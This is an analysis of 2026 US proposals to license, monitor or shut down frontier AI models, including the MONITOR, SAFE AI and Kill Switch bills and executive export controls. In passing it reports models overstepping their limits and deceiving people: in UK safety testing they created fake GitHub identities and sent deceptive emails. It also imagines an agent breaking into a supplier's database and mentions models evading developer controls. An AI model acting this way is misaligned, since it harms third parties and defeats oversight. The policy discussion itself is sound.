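Schiff wrote in September that putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies was one of the most promising ideas, and that only legislation could make every company accept them (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). On 3 December he introduced the MONITOR Act, which he presented as part of a "major AI safety package" in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Under the bill, independent organisations would verify the advanced models it covers, and developers could not release those models without approval.

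Hashim and colleagues remark that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. They are right about the effect on release dates, but a law would also be an opportunity to publish the standard that models must meet. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said on the day of GPT-5.6's limited release that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", apparently not even the administration.

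Under an approval rule, a slow review holds up the developer's release. Suppose a company submits a model on 1 March and the evaluators still haven't finished on 1 June. Unless the law treats a missed deadline as approval, the company has to keep waiting, even if nobody has found anything wrong with the model.

By contrast, under a policy blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed in June, CAISI must test every frontier model before release but cannot block one, and the developer can proceed if CAISI misses its deadline. The institute warned that the strength of such a requirement depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up. A short-staffed agency would therefore let dangerous models be released under the blueprint, whereas under an approval rule it would delay harmless ones.

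If courts treated releasing a model as speech, MONITOR would also face the hardest constitutional challenge and would probably need the *Freedman* safeguards. An emergency power to stop particular models could be a prior restraint too, but it would not hold back every covered model while officials decided.

### Government evaluators and the SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, publicly or internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

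This is close to a licence. It would be one in practice if a developer had to wait for the evaluators to finish and the Secretary to decide before releasing a model. If the developer could release a model that met the standards unless the Secretary objected in time, the Secretary would have a veto instead.

Testing before internal use would help with incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which a release licence would not have prevented. Evaluators on site might have noticed that OpenAI's test environment was not properly isolated.

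The draft would also let CAISI make companies set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into building a model, such as computing power. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which, as Hashim and colleagues point out, would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. No other bill in the group would give the government this much control over a company's research. To enforce a limit on capability growth, officials would need a reliable way to measure it, and developers might reasonably object that they cannot predict how capable a model will be before training it.

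Liability is the only part of the draft that works without an official's decision. Developers would be responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties. For example, if a company's AI agent broke into a supplier's database while working on a coding task, the supplier could sue even if nobody had told the agent to do it. This would give developers a financial reason to be careful whether or not the evaluators had found a problem.

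In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise civil penalties, due process and an emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". They do not say there how large the penalties would be, or what a company could appeal and to whom.

The timetable makes that omission more important. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, so the Secretary could halt a model before the detailed safety standards existed. Developers would still be better off than Anthropic was in June, because an act of Congress would define the danger that justifies an order, but they would have to judge for themselves what counts as "serious".

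### A power to shut systems down

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

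The bill would allow a model to be stopped after release but requires no permission beforehand, so it is not a licence. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the shutdown power as one for certain emergencies. Lieu's office says it covers a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". Unless the bill's text narrows it, that test is much looser, because many frontier models could cause such harm if misused but few are about to cause it.

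A developer cannot keep a working switch for an open-weight model once other people have copies. If the duty to keep one applied to such models, it could amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the most powerful ones.

### What a statute should contain

Anthropic has moved towards accepting a stronger government role. In 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Amodei wanted Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish risk plans before release. By June 2026 the company accepted that a statute should let officials block an unsafe deployment.

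Anthropic's draft bill sets a high bar for blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could do so only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The draft would also override some state laws.

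The figures match those in the July FRONTIER Act, but "imminent" is harder to prove than "material". A model might clearly be able to help someone build a biological weapon over the next year even if no one is known to be trying. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft puts the company's business interests ahead of safety. Anthropic did lose a product for 18 days, which gives it an obvious interest in a high bar but also a fair reason to want a clear one.

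Consumer and AI safety groups asked Senate leaders for much more in a 16 September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They wanted binding federal safety standards, compulsory independent evaluation, and freedom for states to go further. The SAFE AI draft comes closest to meeting these demands, but the revised FRONTIER Act does not meet the first because it has no binding federal standards.

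Londoño of the Cato Institute, who prefers a limited statute to the present arrangement, thinks the risk of political retaliation is especially high for AI because people use it to create expressive content. For instance, an official who disliked a model's answers on politics could delay its release by citing a safety concern.

The Center for American Progress also fears secret demands about content, but it wants the president to have a clear, temporary power to restrict models. It would pair that power with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

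The override is the hardest of these to design. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote alone. It has to pass a measure that the president can veto, and a president who had just restricted a model would probably veto it. A restriction that expired after a fixed period unless Congress extended it would avoid this problem, because the restriction would end if Congress did nothing.

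### Whether the bills would prevent another export control letter

A new procedure for blocking models would restrain officials only if they had to use it. Courts are reluctant to find that a new statute repeals an older one without saying so, so Commerce would keep its export control powers unless Congress explicitly limited them. Hashim and colleagues mention no such limit in the three December bills, and the SAFE AI sponsors mention none in their announcement.

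The gap would matter under every bill. A developer with approval under the MONITOR Act could receive an "is informed" letter the next day. Under the SAFE AI draft, the Commerce Secretary could choose between an emergency order with due process and a letter that courts can hardly review. The FRONTIER Act would also put its regulator in the Commerce Department. Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would have to consult Commerce, but Commerce could still issue a letter on its own.

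Any of the bills would help a company indirectly, because under Justice Jackson's reasoning in the steel case, a president's authority is weaker when he bypasses a procedure Congress has provided. Government lawyers would answer that Congress also provided a procedure in the Export Control Reform Act.

Anthropic's draft could go further, depending on its wording. If "only" applied to every federal power, the government would need proof of an imminent disaster to send another letter like Lutnick's. Hashim would then be right that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today, though today's power rests on a doubtful reading of export law. If "only" applied just to the new power, the government could still send such a letter without that proof.

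The Center for American Progress offers the most direct solution, applying the safeguards "regardless of the authority used". Congress could do this without weakening ordinary export controls. Commerce could still stop a shipment of weights to Beijing, but any order that cuts off a hosted model's American users would have to go through the new procedure. The Remote Access Security Act would widen export controls without adding these safeguards.

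### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. Schiff introduced his bill with about a month left. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

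The new majority makes hearings and votes more likely. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. He told companies in September to police themselves, and a statute would limit a power his officials now use with few constraints.

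Republican support will therefore matter. Maloy backs the draft SAFE AI Act and Moran backs the Kill Switch Act, while Trahan is still talking to Obernolte about the revised FRONTIER Act. An emergency power with a narrow trigger probably has a better chance of passing than full licensing, because it would place fewer demands on companies and wouldn't affect most releases. Even if Trump signed the SAFE AI Act as early as June 2027, most of its measures wouldn't begin until December 2028, a month after the next presidential election.

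## How the executive restrictions compare with a statutory licence

Until Congress passes one of these bills, developers have to deal with the executive arrangements. The table uses the five questions to show how far each arrangement works as a licence. For comparison, it also covers new drugs and the MONITOR Act, the only one of the bills that would create a licence in the strict sense.

| | Does the developer need a yes? | Can officials say no? | Going ahead regardless | Is the standard known? | Outside review |
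|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order, as written | No | No | No penalty | No, it is classified | No refusal to review |
| Letter to Anthropic | Yes, for foreign users | Yes | Civil and criminal penalties | No | Very little |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Not by law, but OpenAI waited for one | Not by law | Unknown | No | Very little |
| August framework: general release | No | No such power reported | No stated penalty | Partly, and only to participants | None known |
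| August framework: early partners | Apparently | Apparently | Unknown | No | None known |
| September accord | No | No | No legal penalty | Minimum standards due in January 2027 | No refusal to review |
| Cryptography request | No | They can only ask | Unknown | No | Very little |
| New drug | Yes | Yes | An offence | Yes | Federal court of appeals |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Yes | A breach of federal law | If the regulator publishes it | Federal courts, unless Congress excludes them |

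Lutnick's letter formally required a licence, so "de facto" describes only its effect on Americans, who lost access to the models even though they needed no licence.

The August framework has two rows in the table because officials say companies decide on general releases themselves, but in mid-September officials were still approving organisations for early access.

Under the accord, only the company's directors can hold a model back. The NSA's request concerned research, and the companies did not legally need permission to continue it.

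### What a refusal would have cost OpenAI

GPT-5.6 is the hardest case to classify because it depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused the government's request. OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary if it could have refused without consequences, but it needed permission in practice if refusing would have brought a letter like the one Anthropic received.

OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13 days, and Fable 5 was offline for 18. On a rough calculation that counts only days off the market and assumes Altman knew both figures in advance, complying was the better choice only if the chance of a letter was above 13/18, or about 72 percent.

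But when Altman told staff about the request on 24 June, Fable 5 had been offline for 12 days with no return date. If he feared a 90-day shutdown, the break-even chance falls to 13/90, or about 14 percent. A shutdown after launch also does more damage per day than a delay before it, because customers are already building on the model.

OpenAI could therefore have sensibly complied even if it thought a letter fairly unlikely. Officials didn't need to make an explicit threat for refusal to be unwise, so OpenAI probably did need their approval for this one release. This doesn't prove that OpenAI complied out of fear, since it also had reasons to cooperate willingly.

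### The argument that it all amounts to licensing

Mowshowitz called the review de facto licensing on the day Trump signed the order, because he expected every developer to find it in its interest to take part. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a former White House adviser on AI who was about to join OpenAI, wrote on 26 June that events had proved this reading correct. Adam Conner's August paper for the Center for American Progress could draw on the whole sequence up to the framework. Put together, their argument has four steps:

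1. Officials have shown that they can take a frontier model off the market.
2. Other developers have reason to expect the same treatment if they ignore a request.
3. These developers therefore wait for officials to agree before they release a model.
4. An arrangement in which developers have to wait for officials to agree is licensing, whatever the law calls it.

The first step is a fact, and the fourth follows from the usual meaning of de facto licensing. The dispute is over the second and third steps.

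A threat can work even if officials rarely carry it out. Commerce is known to have sent only one such letter about AI models, and it lifted the controls after 18 days, but in July Kessler reminded developers that the tool was still available.

The objection is stronger if Anthropic was a special case. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Ball could not tell whether the letter was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", according to the law firm Steptoe. If officials were mainly punishing Anthropic, a developer on good terms with them had little to fear, and the letter was closer to retaliation than to licensing. The request to OpenAI is evidence against this, because the company was on good terms with the administration and still had to limit its launch.

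Just Security argued in June that the courts would immediately stop a permitting process that had no plausible basis in statute. This is probably true of a formal rule. But a court can act only if someone sues, and Legion dropped its lawsuit after the controls ended.

Another objection is that a request is not an order. This matters a great deal in court, but the third step is about what developers do, not what the law requires. The Daily Beast reports that a White House official told Politico the review in the May draft "wasn't mandatory", but that all the companies had agreed to abide by it. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy adds that a classified benchmark pushes companies to take part, because they can only find out whether their model is covered by approaching the government. Reddy also considers that a developer could decline and bet that officials would not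 escalate. No developer is known to have tried this with a model that officials wanted to review.

The later launches are better evidence against the argument. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September and said paying users would get it "in the coming days". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for hacking ability. GPT-5.6 Sol was below that level and still had a restricted launch. The more dangerous model seems to have had the easier launch, although OpenAI had already slowed it down for more safety testing and limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

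Licensing systems also permit releases, so a release does not by itself show that no licence was needed. China's filing system, for example, has allowed hundreds of AI services. The argument that executive restrictions are a form of licensing would be weaker if a company had released a model after officials asked it to hold back, and had faced no consequences. There is no public sign that this happened with GPT-6 Astra.

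Ball was wrong to predict that officials would answer "no" to every general release until they had a safety standard. Fable 5 returned five days after he wrote that, and GPT-5.6 went on general release eight days later, both before officials had finished the framework. Mowshowitz was closer in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, predicting that the White House would let the models through after some delay because blocking them would be too painful.

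Finally, a White House official told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for ...", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. This denial does not cover the approval of early partners, which was the subject of CNBC's report. It would be more convincing if officials promised in writing that no company would face export controls for declining a review, but Kessler had told Congress roughly the opposite.

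On the public evidence, "de facto licensing" accurately describes the general release of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June and July. It also describes the selection of early partners from late June until at least September. For general releases since July, the main evidence of licensing is VandeHei's report that officials had rejected several models, which he did not name.

The executive restrictions may not amount to a licensing system, which normally has an office that issues the licences. In late August, CNN found little agreement in the White House on who was responsible for AI oversight. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who accused officials of "concocting" a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration had done.

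### The two routes compared

| | Executive route in 2026 | Well-drafted statute |
|---|---|---|
| Source of power | Export law, or only a request | An act that names the regulator |
| Standard | Unpublished | Published before anyone applies |
| Deadline | Up to 30 days for the review, none for what follows | Fixed, though a regulator can miss it |
| Reasons | Often spoken, if officials give any | Written |
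| Equal treatment | Letters and calls to single companies | The same rule for every covered developer |
| Appeal | Mostly limited to constitutional and *ultra vires* claims | A hearing, then a court |
| Secrecy | Both the rules and the evidence | Some of the evidence |
| Speed | Hours | Months, unless the act has an emergency power |
| Durability | Until officials change their minds | Until Congress amends the act |

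The advantages of a statutory licence shown in the table depend on what Congress writes. Congress also passed the Export Control Reform Act, and it exempted most decisions under that act from ordinary judicial review. A carelessly drafted licensing act could give developers no more protection than they had in June.

### One developer on each route

Suppose Larkfield, a company with 80 employees, finishes a closed model on 1 March 2027. The model is very good at finding software flaws. Larkfield wants to release it to 40 security teams on 1 April and to the public on 15 April.

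Under the executive restrictions, Larkfield starts at a disadvantage because it has never seen the framework. It has to find out which office to ask, then ask whether its model is covered. Suppose it gets an answer at once and hands the model over on 2 March. For the next 30 days it has to limit which of its own engineers can use the model, which slows their work on the remaining bugs.

On 1 April officials clear 31 of the 40 security teams and give no reason for leaving out the other nine. Those nine may have no way to apply for themselves. Steptoe notes that nobody could apply to join the list for GPT-5.6.

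On 14 April, the day before the public launch, an official calls to ask for two more weeks. Larkfield can lawfully refuse, and its lawyers think refusing would probably have no consequences. But if they are wrong, the company could lose its only product, so it waits. The official calls back on 28 April with no objections, and the model goes on sale the next day. Larkfield has nothing in writing, so a letter from the Commerce Department could still arrive that afternoon.

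Suppose instead that Congress has created a licence modelled on drug approval, but the regulator must decide within 60 days instead of 180. Larkfield read the standard before training its model, and applies on 2 March. On 30 April, the day before the deadline, the regulator refuses in writing because the model produced a working attack on a power company's software in 3 of 50 tests, and the standard allows none.

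Larkfield could appeal, but a court would take months, and by then the model would be out of date. Instead it trains a better filter, applies again on 14 May and gets its licence on 1 July.

The statutory route takes nine weeks longer, and the security teams have to wait until July unless the act gives them early access. But Larkfield knows exactly what to fix, can give its investors a timetable, and has a licence that the regulator can withdraw only by a set procedure. On the executive route, the model might go on sale in April with the same weakness, because Larkfield never learns what officials tested or found.

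A large developer would have an easier time on the executive route. It would have seen the framework in August 2026 and might have commented on the draft. When the official asked for two more weeks, the developer's chief executive could have called a cabinet secretary.

### What the executive route does well

Executive restrictions let officials act on a danger within hours, as they did on 12 June. A statute can allow the same speed. Drug law, for example, lets the health secretary suspend a medicine before any hearing. But Congress had granted no such power for AI by June 2026, so officials who believed there was an emergency had to use the powers they already had. Even Conner's paper accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have acted similarly.

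Later tests gave some support to the general concern about these models. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations while testing Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Nolan reports. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off key safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had the same versions. The danger also differed from the one officials had feared in June, which was that people would misuse the models.

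Officials can also rely on secret evidence. Suppose the NSA learns from an intercepted message that a foreign intelligence service is close to obtaining a model. The agency could lose its source if it explained this in public. Judges can examine secret evidence in private, so a statutory licence could allow for it too, though more slowly. There is also a case for keeping some of the tests secret, though not the rules. A full description would show adversaries what officials check and what they don't, as The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) points out.

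An act of Congress is harder to make flexible. Ball thought that a safety standard written in June might be irrelevant by September. He also expects the computing power needed for a given capability to fall quickly, which is a problem for any law that defines frontier models by the size of the training run. Officials with discretion can change the test whenever the models change.

Their work could also help Congress later. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights commentary, the June order rules out an FDA for AI but also builds "the scaffolding" for compulsory review, because it requires a benchmark that can measure when a model has become dangerous.

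However, both routes only gain time. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic "Fable" Saga Proves* (2026) estimated in June that other frontier models were at most a few months behind Anthropic's, and open-source models less than a year. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Holding a model back for a few weeks is worthwhile if defenders use the time to patch their systems, but it does little good if only the developer's competitors use it.

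### What it costs

Because officials decide case by case and in secret, outsiders cannot tell a security judgement from a favour. Conner gives the example of a president who holds back one company's model but allows the release of a model from a competitor in which he or his family has invested. There is no evidence that this has happened. But early access is already worth lobbying for. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that membership of the trusted partner programme "may be one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

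Restrictions on releases can also reduce investors' returns. Ball says developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the first few months after its release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. If that period lasts 20 weeks, a 13-day delay removes nearly a tenth of it. He adds that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell worldwide, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve a hundred approved customers.

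So far there is little sign of such a retreat. Semafor mentioned in June that OpenAI was considering delaying its stock market listing, but called this perhaps a coincidence, since the company's executives were also nervous about how SpaceX's shares had performed. A predictable delay of the same length would also do less harm, because a company can plan for it.

Foreign customers have to consider that they might lose access. In July 2025 Trump created a programme to sell packages of American AI abroad, with benefits including faster export licences. A week after the letter to Anthropic, Ball told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that the letter showed the strategy behind this programme was "no longer relevant to decision makers". The models came back after 18 days, but a foreign customer such as a Norwegian hospital can't assume that the next interruption will be as short.

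The restrictions also affect allied governments. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until it was sure that American systems were secure, according to a report cited in Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, had warned in June that decisions about access were quietly moving out of open politics.

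The most worrying risk for safety is that developers may say less about what their models can do. Anthropic warned officials and the public about Mythos in April. By late June, David Sacks was blaming the company for the scrutiny that followed, saying that Amodei had "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Another developer could conclude that it is safer to test less thoroughly or describe the results more mildly.

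OpenAI's behaviour is some evidence against this, because it publicly gave GPT-6 Astra the highest cyber rating any of its models had received. But OpenAI is large and well connected, and it had already been through the process once. A smaller company with one product would have more reason to keep quiet.

### Which faults a statute would cure

A good statute would fix the problems that arise because companies don't know the rules. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) quotes Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complaining in July of "far too much confusion" about the vetting process. With published criteria, a company could learn whether its model was covered, and with written reasons, it could learn what to change. An appeal may come too late to help the model in question, as it did for Larkfield, but a court ruling would still bind officials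 in later cases.

A statute could also require developers to report dangerous capabilities, so that a company could no longer avoid restrictions by keeping quiet. This would only partly solve the problem, because developers can report only what they find, and a developer that needs to pass a test has a reason not to look too hard for dangerous capabilities. Independent testers would help, provided the companies did not choose them for being lenient.

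A statutory licence would probably delay releases for longer than the executive restrictions do. The restrictions held up GPT-5.6 for less than two weeks, and few licensing agencies decide that quickly. A licence would also cover developers that officials do not currently restrict. Some of the added delay would be worthwhile if the regulator used it to run tests that officials in a hurry would skip.

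Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, is a danger under both executive restrictions and a statutory licence. Just Security suggested that the largest developers may be content with informal deals while they have access to the White House, because they can influence how officials use their discretion. It warned that making the process mandatory would only lock in this advantage. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made a related argument three years earlier in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He opposed strict licensing of AI models because it would concentrate power and leave society less able to defend itself.

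The open-weight exemption spares developers of open models the review, but some of them told Nolan they feared that customers would come to prefer closed models with the government's approval. A statutory licence that exempted open models would create the same problem, and one that covered them would impose its costs on developers who often have much less money.

Political pressure would also continue under a statutory licence. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in the summer of 2026 that the president can dismiss the heads of agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission at will. It made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Ben Rossen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, applied the ruling to a hypothetical Frontier AI Commission with power to license training runs and restrict releases. Under the ruling, Congress could not stop a president from firing the commission's leaders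 because he disliked their decisions. The bills now before Congress would not create such a body, and most would put the regulator under the Commerce Secretary, who can already send export control letters.

Ball proposes that elected politicians and their appointees set the safety standard, and that private technical bodies, supervised by the government, determine whether a developer meets it. A president could still pressure the officials who supervise these bodies. But to block a model that had passed, those officials would have to overrule a written technical finding, which the developer could show to a judge.
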